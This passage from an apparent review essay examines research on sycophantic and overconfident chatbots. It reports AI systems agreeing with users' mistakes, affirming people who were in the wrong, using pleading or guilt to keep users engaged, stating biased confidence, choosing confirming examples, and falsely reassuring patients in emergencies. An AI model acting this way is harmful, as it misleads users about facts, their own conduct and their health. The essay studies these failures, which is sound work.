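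The experiment does not demonstrate a false sense of security, because Jessie did not tell anyone that they were safe or that its advice was sound, and several of the replies made people uncomfortable. It does help answer whether a provider that profits from engagement would do better to comfort its users or to unsettle them, which the economic models left open. Unsettling people kept them engaged for longer, at least over a few minutes. The experiment also shows that time spent in an app can rise while people are trying to leave it.

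In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of these exchanges and asked whether they would stop using an app that behaved like this. On a scale from 0 to 100, the intention to leave averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the arm-grabbing and 70 after the plea. It averaged 43 after the hint, not significantly different from the neutral reply, although people rated the hint as more manipulative. These are stated intentions about an imaginary app. If real customers react the same way, a company that watches for complaints and cancellations would have reason to remove the pleading and the arm-grabbing but could keep the hint, which kept people longest.

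## Do users prefer assistants that are less reliable?

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. But Claim 3, that users reward systems tuned for approval, depends on how users react when an assistant contradicts them. Companies' own results can't settle this, because an update that makes a chatbot more agreeable often changes other things too. In an experiment, researchers can change how readily an assistant agrees while keeping the underlying model the same.

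### One model with four personas

Naveed and Fain used written instructions to give one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different personas. The objective persona had to put accuracy ahead of agreement, stay respectful, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. The mildly sycophantic persona looked for ways the user might be right and disagreed very gently. The strongly sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy. The default had no such instructions.

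Naveed and Fain first tested the personas on general knowledge. They then used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a user who favoured a different answer repeatedly challenged each persona. Separately, 200 people each talked with one persona about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, then rated that persona on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher each persona scored than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

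| Persona | General knowledge | Accuracy after challenges | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 54.3% | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The personas had about the same level of knowledge, but some gave in far more easily when challenged. However, the challenges were unusually persistent. In a milder test, where the user asked whether the model was sure, the objective persona wrongly changed its answer 4.2% of the time and the strongly sycophantic one 15.4%. The difference in ordinary use is probably closer to the one in this milder test.

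Participants rated the default persona higher than the objective one, with average satisfaction of 4.41 compared with 3.76 and average trust of 4.26 compared with 3.73, even though the default was 22 points less accurate under pressure. The strongly sycophantic persona was another 51 points less accurate, but the sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. With only about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small gain in ratings, but its results give providers little reason to make an ordinary assistant more sycophantic.

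The default assistant already sided with the user 72–80% of the time on three sets of opinion questions, whereas a neutral system would have done so about half the time. The practical question is therefore whether a provider would lose approval by making its assistant more candid.

This experiment can't fully answer whether users prefer less reliable assistants, because the accuracy scores and the ratings came from different tasks. Nobody who rated the objective persona had seen it resist a mistake. The four-day week question has no correct answer, so participants had little accuracy to weigh against any dislike of being disagreed with. The instructions also changed the assistant's tone, not just its willingness to agree, so people may have objected to how it disagreed. Naveed and Fain accept both limits and say their results don't show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers.

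Participants changed their opinion in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. Their confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the default one. Becoming less sure about a contested policy can be a sensible result of a discussion, but people may not appreciate it. Participants didn't talk significantly longer to the personas they liked better, and discussions averaged about 3.4 exchanges.

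In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them using feedback from one AI persona. Those given the objective persona added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those given the mildly sycophantic one. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, although the task may have been too easy to reveal one.

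### Advice about quarrels

Disagreement matters more when the question is whether the user behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old.

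Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the community. The first experiment also varied the reply's tone, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that was either affirming or not. The table gives the estimated effect of affirmation on seven-point scales.

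| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
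| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, affirmation made people about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Someone wrongly told that they did nothing wrong can have a false sense of security about a friendship and may skip precautions such as an apology.

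This supports claim 3 more directly than Naveed and Fain's discussions do, because people preferred the reply that gave them a less accurate picture of their conduct, at least by the community's standard. Participants often described affirming models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they probably didn't think they were choosing comfort over truth.

However, the experiments compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. Without a neutral comparison, the results may reflect dislike of criticism more than a liking for flattery. Naveed and Fain's ratings fit this explanation, since approval was lower for the objective persona but did not rise with extra sycophancy. Raters have similarly marked down expressions of doubt without favouring emphatic confidence. If this pattern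 is general, training on approval would mainly remove unwelcome corrections, and users may find their absence harder to notice than added praise.

It is also unclear how often the affirming model was wrong in the live chats. The model received only the participant's account, and nobody established who was at fault. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts. Some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The imagined disputes did come with a verdict from the community, but participants were judging somebody else's behaviour as if it were their own.

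### Does a warm manner reduce accuracy?

Many companies want their chatbots to be friendly, though they rarely instruct them to agree with users' mistakes. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether friendliness alone could make a model less reliable.

For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 replies from real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite them more warmly without changing their meaning or facts. The instructions asked for "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and a style suited to a trusted friend. The researchers then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, to imitate the rewritten replies.

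The warm models made more errors on all four tests:

- medical questions: 8.6 percentage points more;
- questions that invite common falsehoods: 8.4 points more;
- questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation: 5.4 points more;
- trivia: 4.9 points more.

The average increase, allowing for differences between models and tests, was 7.43 points. The increase of 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract is larger than the average increase on any of the four tests.

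An increase in errors of this size can change whether users should rely on a system. In the earlier example, where a check costs $10 and an undetected error costs $100, a user of a 92% reliable system does best not to check. If warmth lowers the system's reliability to 85%, the same user should check every answer, but the warmer manner gives them less reason to think they need to.

The gap between the warm and original models varied with what users said. It was 11.9 points when they expressed sadness, 11 points when they stated a false belief, and about 5 points when they expressed admiration or deference towards the model. In the paper's illustration, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

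Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks on whether something other than warmth explained the errors:

1. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often.
2. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points.
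3. Three models trained in the same way on cold, direct versions of the replies did about as well as the originals, or better.
4. Instructions to be warm, given to three models without any retraining, also tended to increase errors, but less and not as consistently.

The comparison with cold training is the most useful, because it suggests that training on a new style does not by itself reduce accuracy. However, the instructions for the warm rewrites asked for replies that validated the user's feelings as well as being friendly, and the models may have learned to validate beliefs too. A company with a more elaborate training process might avoid this.

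None of these models were trained on approval ratings, and the experiment did not test whether users preferred the warm versions. People only confirmed that they sounded warmer. Meta's experiment with heart reactions provides some of the missing evidence, because giving more weight to users' approval made the chatbot more effusive. Together, the experiments suggest that training on approval could increase errors by making a chatbot's tone warmer, but neither tested the whole sequence. A company that checked only standard tests of knowledge and mathematics could easily miss the increase in errors, since most of the warm models did as well on those tests as before.

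### Ratings of real conversations

Paid participants in short experiments may not behave like people who bring their own problems to a chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer website for Anthropic's chatbot, over one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify the conversations by their potential for three kinds of "disempowerment":

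- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, for example because the chatbot confirms a delusion.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by asking for the exact words of a break-up message.

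Of the three kinds, reality distortion is the closest to a false sense of security. Its severe form appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million daily conversations would have about 76,000 such cases a day. Severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5% of those on health and wellness, and less than 1% of those on software development.

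In cases with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the chatbot most often validated something the user already believed and seldom made up false information. Most of these cases therefore look more like sycophancy than like the invented court citations in the lawyers' brief.

Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The pattern held across subject areas, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones would not fully explain it.

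Ratings differed more when there were signs that a distortion had affected the user. Conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs still had above-average ratings. Some of these users had acted on their beliefs, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most still expressed those beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users seemed to have made judgements or taken actions that conflicted with their own values. Some of these users had sent a message Claude drafted and immediately regretted it.

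We would expect this if people withdraw approval only when they notice a problem. But the method may exaggerate the contrast. Remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" helped to identify users who had adopted a false belief, but a satisfied user would also write that. Expressions of regret helped to identify the other cases, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to press thumbs-up.

Observational data have other limits. Each rating covered a whole conversation, so the user may have been responding to a useful paragraph elsewhere in it. People who come looking for validation may be easier to please, and we don't know how the same people would have rated a franker answer. The classifier's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusual.

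Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of the company's reward models would pass this preference on to a chatbot. They generated 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to pick the best from groups of different sizes. Picking from larger groups barely changed the share of disempowering answers. This reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, therefore neither reproduced users' apparent preference nor corrected for it. If a chatbot already gives disempowering answers, training it with this reward model would probably leave most of them in place.

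### When agreement lowers trust

Other experiments have found that sycophancy can reduce users' trust. In María Victoria Carro's 2024 study "Flattering to Deceive", participants answered factual questions with help from either the standard ChatGPT or a version designed to be sycophantic, and they could check what it told them. They had to use the assistant at first and could then decide whether to continue. Those with the sycophantic version reported trusting it less and relied on it less when they had the choice.

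Yuan Sun and Ting Wang (2025) varied friendliness and sycophancy separately in an experiment with 224 people. Users trusted an unfriendly assistant more when it agreed with them, but they trusted a friendly one less and found it less authentic. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that affirmation increased trust in the adviser's integrity by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was neutral and machine-like, although this difference was only just statistically significant. The tone made no significant difference to how right people felt they were. Flattery may therefore still change someone's mind even when it seems less sincere.

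Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, found no steady rise in sycophancy across three generations of Google's Gemini models, although we might expect one if users consistently rewarded agreement. Keough, an independent researcher, gave eight versions of the models 350 prompts designed to provoke sycophancy. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most sycophantic, the average was 1.90 for generation 2.0, 2.64 for generation 2.5 and 2.01 for generation 3.0. Demands for praise drew the most sycophantic answers, with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 4.15.

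Sycophancy fell in generation 3.0 of Google's models, despite any pressure on the company to please users. The audit contains no user ratings, so we can't tell whether people preferred the more sycophantic generation or why the behaviour changed.

More sycophantic answers also tended to get worse scores for truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.40. This is weak evidence that sycophancy made the models less accurate, because the same AI judge gave both scores at once and 94% of answers got the best possible score for truthfulness. The main judge, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, was also one of the models tested and was rated the least sycophantic. Keough checked its judgements against those of five people, but these included himself and three members of his family.

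### When do approval and reliability diverge?

Pleasing the user conflicts with being reliable when the user is wrong or hopes for an answer that isn't true. In those cases, how much approval an assistant gains by agreeing depends on how much people dislike being contradicted and how often they discover the error.

Suppose an assistant's rating falls by 0.6 points out of 5 when it contradicts a mistaken user, roughly the difference in satisfaction that Naveed and Fain found between the objective persona and the default. Suppose the rating falls by 2 points if the user discovers that the assistant endorsed a mistake. Agreeing then gets a higher average rating if users discover fewer than 30% of the endorsed mistakes before they rate the answer.

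The experiments may disagree because only some participants could discover a problem before rating the assistant. Carro's participants could check the answers to factual questions, so they might catch a sycophantic assistant. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated their adviser before they could find out how the other person would react to a missing apology. The Claude users who regretted a message had discovered the problem by the end of the conversation, and they gave low ratings.

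The rating penalty for contradicting users probably also varies, because being wrong about a trivia question is less painful than being wrong about a marriage or a symptom. If contradiction lowers the rating by 1.2 points instead of 0.6, agreeing earns a better rating unless users discover at least 60% of the mistakes. Claim 3 is therefore most plausible for personal questions on which people want a particular answer and learn the truth late, and much less plausible for work they can check straight away.

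A more tactful assistant might be able to contradict users without displeasing them as much, while remaining just as accurate. Naveed and Fain's experiment can't show how much tact would help, because their objective persona differed from the others in both tone and willingness to disagree.

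## Does a reassuring answer lead people to rely on it too much?

People's preference for confident or agreeable answers would do little harm if they checked those answers just as carefully. Claim 4 is that users read reassurance as a sign of reliability and so check less. Supporting it requires evidence about what people do after reading an answer, but most experiments on users' preferences recorded only how much people said they liked or trusted an assistant.

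### Trust, belief and reliance

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, and it says yes. A researcher could ask the person to rate their trust in the chatbot, ask how likely they think this answer is to be right, or watch whether they take both medicines without asking a pharmacist.

These measures of trust, belief and reliance can give different results. Someone who distrusts chatbots in general may still find this answer convincing. Someone who thinks it has a 90% chance of being right may still ring the pharmacist, because a mistake could be serious. Someone who can't reach a pharmacist may take the medicines despite strong doubts. Researchers can identify overreliance only from what people do when a check is possible and worth making.

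### Why a calibrated model can have miscalibrated users

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far apart they are. To calculate it, we sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

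ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total.

As an invented example, suppose a model gives 100 answers. It internally assigns 60 of them a 90% probability of being right, and 54 are right. It assigns the other 40 a 50% probability, and 20 are right. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. But the user sees only fluent explanations, and puts the chance of being right at 95% for the first 60 answers and 85% for the other 40. The user's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.17, or 17 percentage points. The 40 answers with the lower probability account for 14 of those points, because the wording didn't show that they were less likely to be right.

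Someone can have a low ECE without knowing which answers to check. In the same example, a user who gave every answer a 74% chance of being right would have an ECE of zero, since 74 of the 100 answers are right, but couldn't tell which ones were wrong. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

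Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers, using experiments with 301 Americans. In the first, 122 people read the explanations that models normally give and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities were much better calibrated than the readers' estimates and much better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

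| Model and questions | Model's internal probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly erred by overestimating the models. The choice of questions may partly explain this, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 got only 55% and 50% right, so readers used to better performance on easier questions would have guessed too high whatever the wording. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

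The other 179 participants read explanations that said the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Their confidence rose when the model expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them spot wrong answers. Their average score for telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its level of certainty.

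When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. So people can use the wording to judge how reliable an answer is when it accurately reflects the model's confidence.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Relying on the model this often may have been sensible. When participants overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most participants lacked the expertise to do better, and the experiment did not test whether they would have looked up an answer if they could.

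### Does confident wording change what people do?

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and showed them hard geography questions in that language and in English. Participants saw only the opening words of the AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves.

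Rathi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and two Llama models to answer exam questions and express how certain they were. They then multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that were wrong by the share of strongly worded replies that people relied on. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Language | People relied on strong wording | Strongly worded answers that were wrong | Estimated share both wrong and relied on |
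|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is a calculation, and nobody observed people relying on these wrong answers. It combines errors on exam questions with choices about geography questions. It also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, which is plausible when the answer is hidden but less so when people can read it and notice that it looks odd.

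If 89% of strongly worded English answers are right, relying on 66% of them isn't necessarily overreliance either. In the earlier example, a check costs $10 and an undetected error costs $100, so leaving an answer unchecked costs $11 on average, and the user should check them all. If an error cost only $50, that average would fall to $5.50, and the user would do best to check none.

The same phrase can signal different levels of reliability in different models, which is a stronger reason for concern. When the smaller Llama model used strong wording, it was wrong 38% of the time in English and 77% of the time in German. A user who has learned how often one system is right when it says "definitely" could badly misjudge another.

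Rathi and colleagues also note that people tend to rely more on plain statements than on emphatic ones. The reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* scored plain statements highest. Training on approval may therefore favour the wording that people are least likely to check, without making the model sound boastful. Hedging may not always help, because participants relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English.

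Confident wording can also make people read less critically. For *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a description of a situation, and an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, followed by its reasoning. They planted errors in some of the reasoning and varied its tone with words such as "might" or "definitely". Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement and trust from 1 to 7.

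| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Participants trusted the system no more when its tone was confident than when it was neutral, but they were less likely to report an error. A study that measured only trust would have missed this effect, which is closer to what claim 4 predicts than higher trust ratings would be.

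Park and colleagues describe the percentages in the table as averages over three types of planted error, but they look too low for that. People reported errors in 39% to 69% of the flawed examples, depending on the type of error, and in 15.5% of the sound ones. If the groups were equal in size, the average would be about 58% for the flawed examples alone and 48% with the sound ones included. The table's percentages therefore probably include sound examples, where reporting an error was a mistake, so a confident tone may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections.

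In the experiment, the researchers also asked people directly whether there was an error, which probably made them more careful than they would be at home. The evidence that tone affects scrutiny is useful, but each person made only one judgement. All three research teams paid participants a flat fee or an hourly rate, and none put them in a situation like the one with the two medicines, where a wrong answer could do real harm.

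### How far can a model's stated confidence be believed?

People respond to confident wording, so it matters whether that confidence tracks accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On multiple-choice exam questions, this training and the switch to a chat format raised average accuracy from 68% to 73%. But the models' internal probabilities became a worse guide to how likely their answers were to be right. Average expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between those probabilities and actual accuracy, rose from 0.06 to 0.22.

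This resembles claim 2, that optimising for approval raises reassurance faster than reliability. However, assistants learn from example answers as well as from human preferences, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. It also looks only at internal probabilities, which most users never see.

The researchers therefore also asked the models how confident they were that each of the four possible answers was right. They wrote each answer into a conversation twice, once as the model's own and once as the user's. Only one answer can be right, so the confidence levels should add up to 100%. The total averaged between 198% and 315% for answers presented as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% for answers presented as the user's.

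When models had to state their confidence as a percentage, they were on average 18 percentage points more confident in an answer that appeared as their own. When they had to choose a phrase ranging from "very low" to "very high", the difference was 27 points. For GPT-5.2, a newer commercial model, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

These totals probably exaggerate how misleading a model's stated confidence is in ordinary use, because three of the four answers to each question were wrong and the researchers attributed them to the model whether or not it would have chosen them. The comparison still shows that stated confidence depends on who seems to have given an answer, which has nothing to do with whether the answer is correct.

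This bias towards the model's own answers is the opposite of sycophancy, which would make the model more confident in the user's answers. But both make "are you sure?" a poor test of whether an answer is correct. The model may overstate its confidence because the answer is its own, or abandon a correct answer because it treats the question as an objection.

### Why even a rational user can be misled

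A chatbot can also mislead people by choosing which true things to show them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models a user who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes the chatbot's examples are a fair sample. If the chatbot picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, the user becomes more certain without getting any closer to the truth.

Suppose a user wants to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. They think two rules are equally likely: any three even numbers, or only even numbers that rise by two. Suppose also that one in ten sequences of even numbers happens to rise by two. The user suggests the narrower rule, and the chatbot offers 8-10-12 as a further example. A sequence that rises by two was certain under the narrow rule but had only a 10% chance under the broad one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the narrow rule becomes

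(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91%.

A second such example raises the user's confidence to 99%. If the broad rule is the true one, the user is almost certain of something false, even though every example was genuine. With a fair sample, each example would have had a 90% chance of exposing the mistake.

Batista and Griffiths prove that such users learn nothing on average. In the example, half of the users suggest the narrow rule, and seeing one case that fits it raises their confidence in it to 91%. The other half suggest the broad rule, and seeing one case that fits it lowers their confidence in the narrow rule to 9% on average. Average confidence in the narrow rule across all users therefore stays at 50%, whichever rule is true.

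A user who knew how the chatbot chose its examples would ignore them. As with the provider that labels every answer "rely on this", the user misjudges how freely the system gives reassurance, and can make this mistake without any wishful thinking.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who tried to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers with the help of GPT-5.1-Chat. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

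| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The standard chatbot, which had no special instructions, had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random sequences were five times as likely to find the rule as those who used the standard chatbot, and most of those who saw random sequences but didn't find the rule learned to doubt their guess. With a fifth version, which was instructed to praise people but not how to choose sequences, 11.8% of participants found the rule. The choice of sequences may therefore matter more than the praise.

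The researchers had predicted a difference in success between participants whose sequences fitted their guesses and those whose sequences contradicted them, but the difference they found was not statistically significant. In the random group, 16% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guesses, but this gap is too small to explain the fivefold difference in success. The task took about five minutes, paid $1.10 and had no consequences outside the study.

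The experiment measured belief, so we don't know whether participants would have acted on their mistaken rules. It also doesn't show why the standard chatbot confirmed people's guesses. Batista and Griffiths mention training on human approval as one possible cause, but the model may also have treated a guess as a request for an example of it.

### Which errors do people notice?

In Park and colleagues' experiment, participants reported an error in 69% of the examples that contained a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those that left out an important step. Omissions are harder to spot because nothing in the text shows them, so readers have to know what should have been there. Some participants may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention.

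People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had seen sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who reported an error gave it 1.99. Noticing an error may not explain the whole difference, because distrustful people may look harder for errors. Omissions were also the most common type of error the researchers found in reasoning from six models when they had not planted any errors. The chatbot that confirmed people's guesses about number sequences is an extreme case, because people could have checked each example and found nothing wrong.

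When people do see errors, they can react too strongly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which 2,367 people forecast either business students' performance or US states' rank by number of airline passengers. Participants chose whether a bonus for accuracy would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Some saw how the model's forecasts compared with the true results before they chose.

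Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than people in every experiment. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error for the students and 90–97% more for the airline passengers. Seeing the model's errors reduced people's confidence in it, but seeing the larger human errors mostly didn't reduce their confidence in the human. In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts and $1.38 using their own.

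This result, obtained with money at stake, is good evidence against the idea that people trust machines whatever happens. Before seeing any errors, participants had more confidence in the model than in the human. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) also reports that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, so distrust of algorithms does not seem to be a fixed attitude.

However, participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments learned the true result straight after each forecast, which people who ask a chatbot about a symptom seldom do. The model also gave them numbers without any soothing explanation. The experiments suggest that experience can correct misplaced trust when people can see the errors, but they didn't test whether a warm or confident explanation would have softened people's reaction to those errors.

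Too little trust is also a problem outside the laboratory. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and those that did made fewer errors. The firms that used them may have been better run in other ways. But a user who abandons a good system after one visible mistake may well turn to something worse, including their own judgement. In the paper's three experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

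Strong reactions to visible errors also affect what a provider learns from usage figures. If people stop using a system after they catch a contradiction but keep using it when they don't notice an omission, a provider that tunes the system for return visits has more reason to fix contradictions than omissions.

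## Has false reassurance harmed people seeking health or crisis help?

OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to Michigan Public's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Some of them need hospital care, and a falsely reassuring answer could be fatal. Medicine is an obvious place to test claim 5, that people are harmed because some of the errors they stop catching are serious. But most of the evidence comes from fictional patients, and none of the main studies compares the same system with and without training on approval.

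### "I am fine" and "it would have told me"

A chatbot can falsely reassure people that they are fine, or that it would have told them if something were wrong. Someone who wrongly believes they are fine may not see a doctor that day, but someone who relies on the chatbot to warn them may also stop asking anyone else, possibly for months.

Relying on a chatbot can mislead people even if everything it tells them is true. Suppose 5% of people who describe a certain symptom are in danger, and the chatbot needlessly warns 20% of the others. If it warns 90% of those in danger, someone who gets no warning has a 0.65% chance of being in danger. If it warns only 50% of those in danger, the chance is 3.2%. A user who gets no warning and believes the chatbot warns 90% of people in danger, when it really warns 50%, underestimates their own risk about fivefold.

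### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health rated too low

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 patient descriptions and presented each in 16 variants, which differed in details such as the patient's race and sex. The system had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department now. Three doctors had decided which level or levels were right for each patient.

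ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to an emergency department in 33 of 64 responses (52%) about an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Of these 33 errors, 28 concerned the asthma attack. The system never rated the emergency too low in a further 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the body's main artery.

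Some of the wrong answers were openly reassuring. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* quotes one that told the asthma patient they could still talk in full sentences, "which is reassuring", though it added that the attack was persisting. By the doctors' standard, this answer gave the patient false reassurance about their condition.

It is much less clear that training on approval caused the false reassurance, because the system also often erred in the other direction. It recommended too much care in 65% of responses to patients who could safely have stayed at home, rising to 95% when the patient gave only symptoms and history. A system that had learned to tell people they were fine would not send so many to a doctor. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that its training data may have contained too few cases at either extreme. One of the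 journal's reviewers offered a similar explanation in the peer review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

The researchers also tested whether the system would defer to relatives or friends who played down the symptoms, which is closer to a test of sycophancy. In borderline cases, where doctors accepted either of two levels, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses with such remarks, compared with 3.3% without them. The paper's abstract says that most changes were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 out of 40, and those 40 include changes in responses without any such remark. Therefore, at most 21 of the 240 responses to patients with a dismissive relative or friend moved towards less urgent care.

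Nearly all the changed recommendations stayed within the range that doctors accepted. In clear cases that needed urgent or emergency care, ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 17.9% of responses when there was no dismissive remark and 13.4% when there was one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other people's opinions influenced the system in borderline cases, but the experiment does not show that it simply agreed with them.

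### How much depends on the test?

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose a one-letter answer, even if it would normally ask a question. According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that people use the product in conversations where they can answer follow-up questions.

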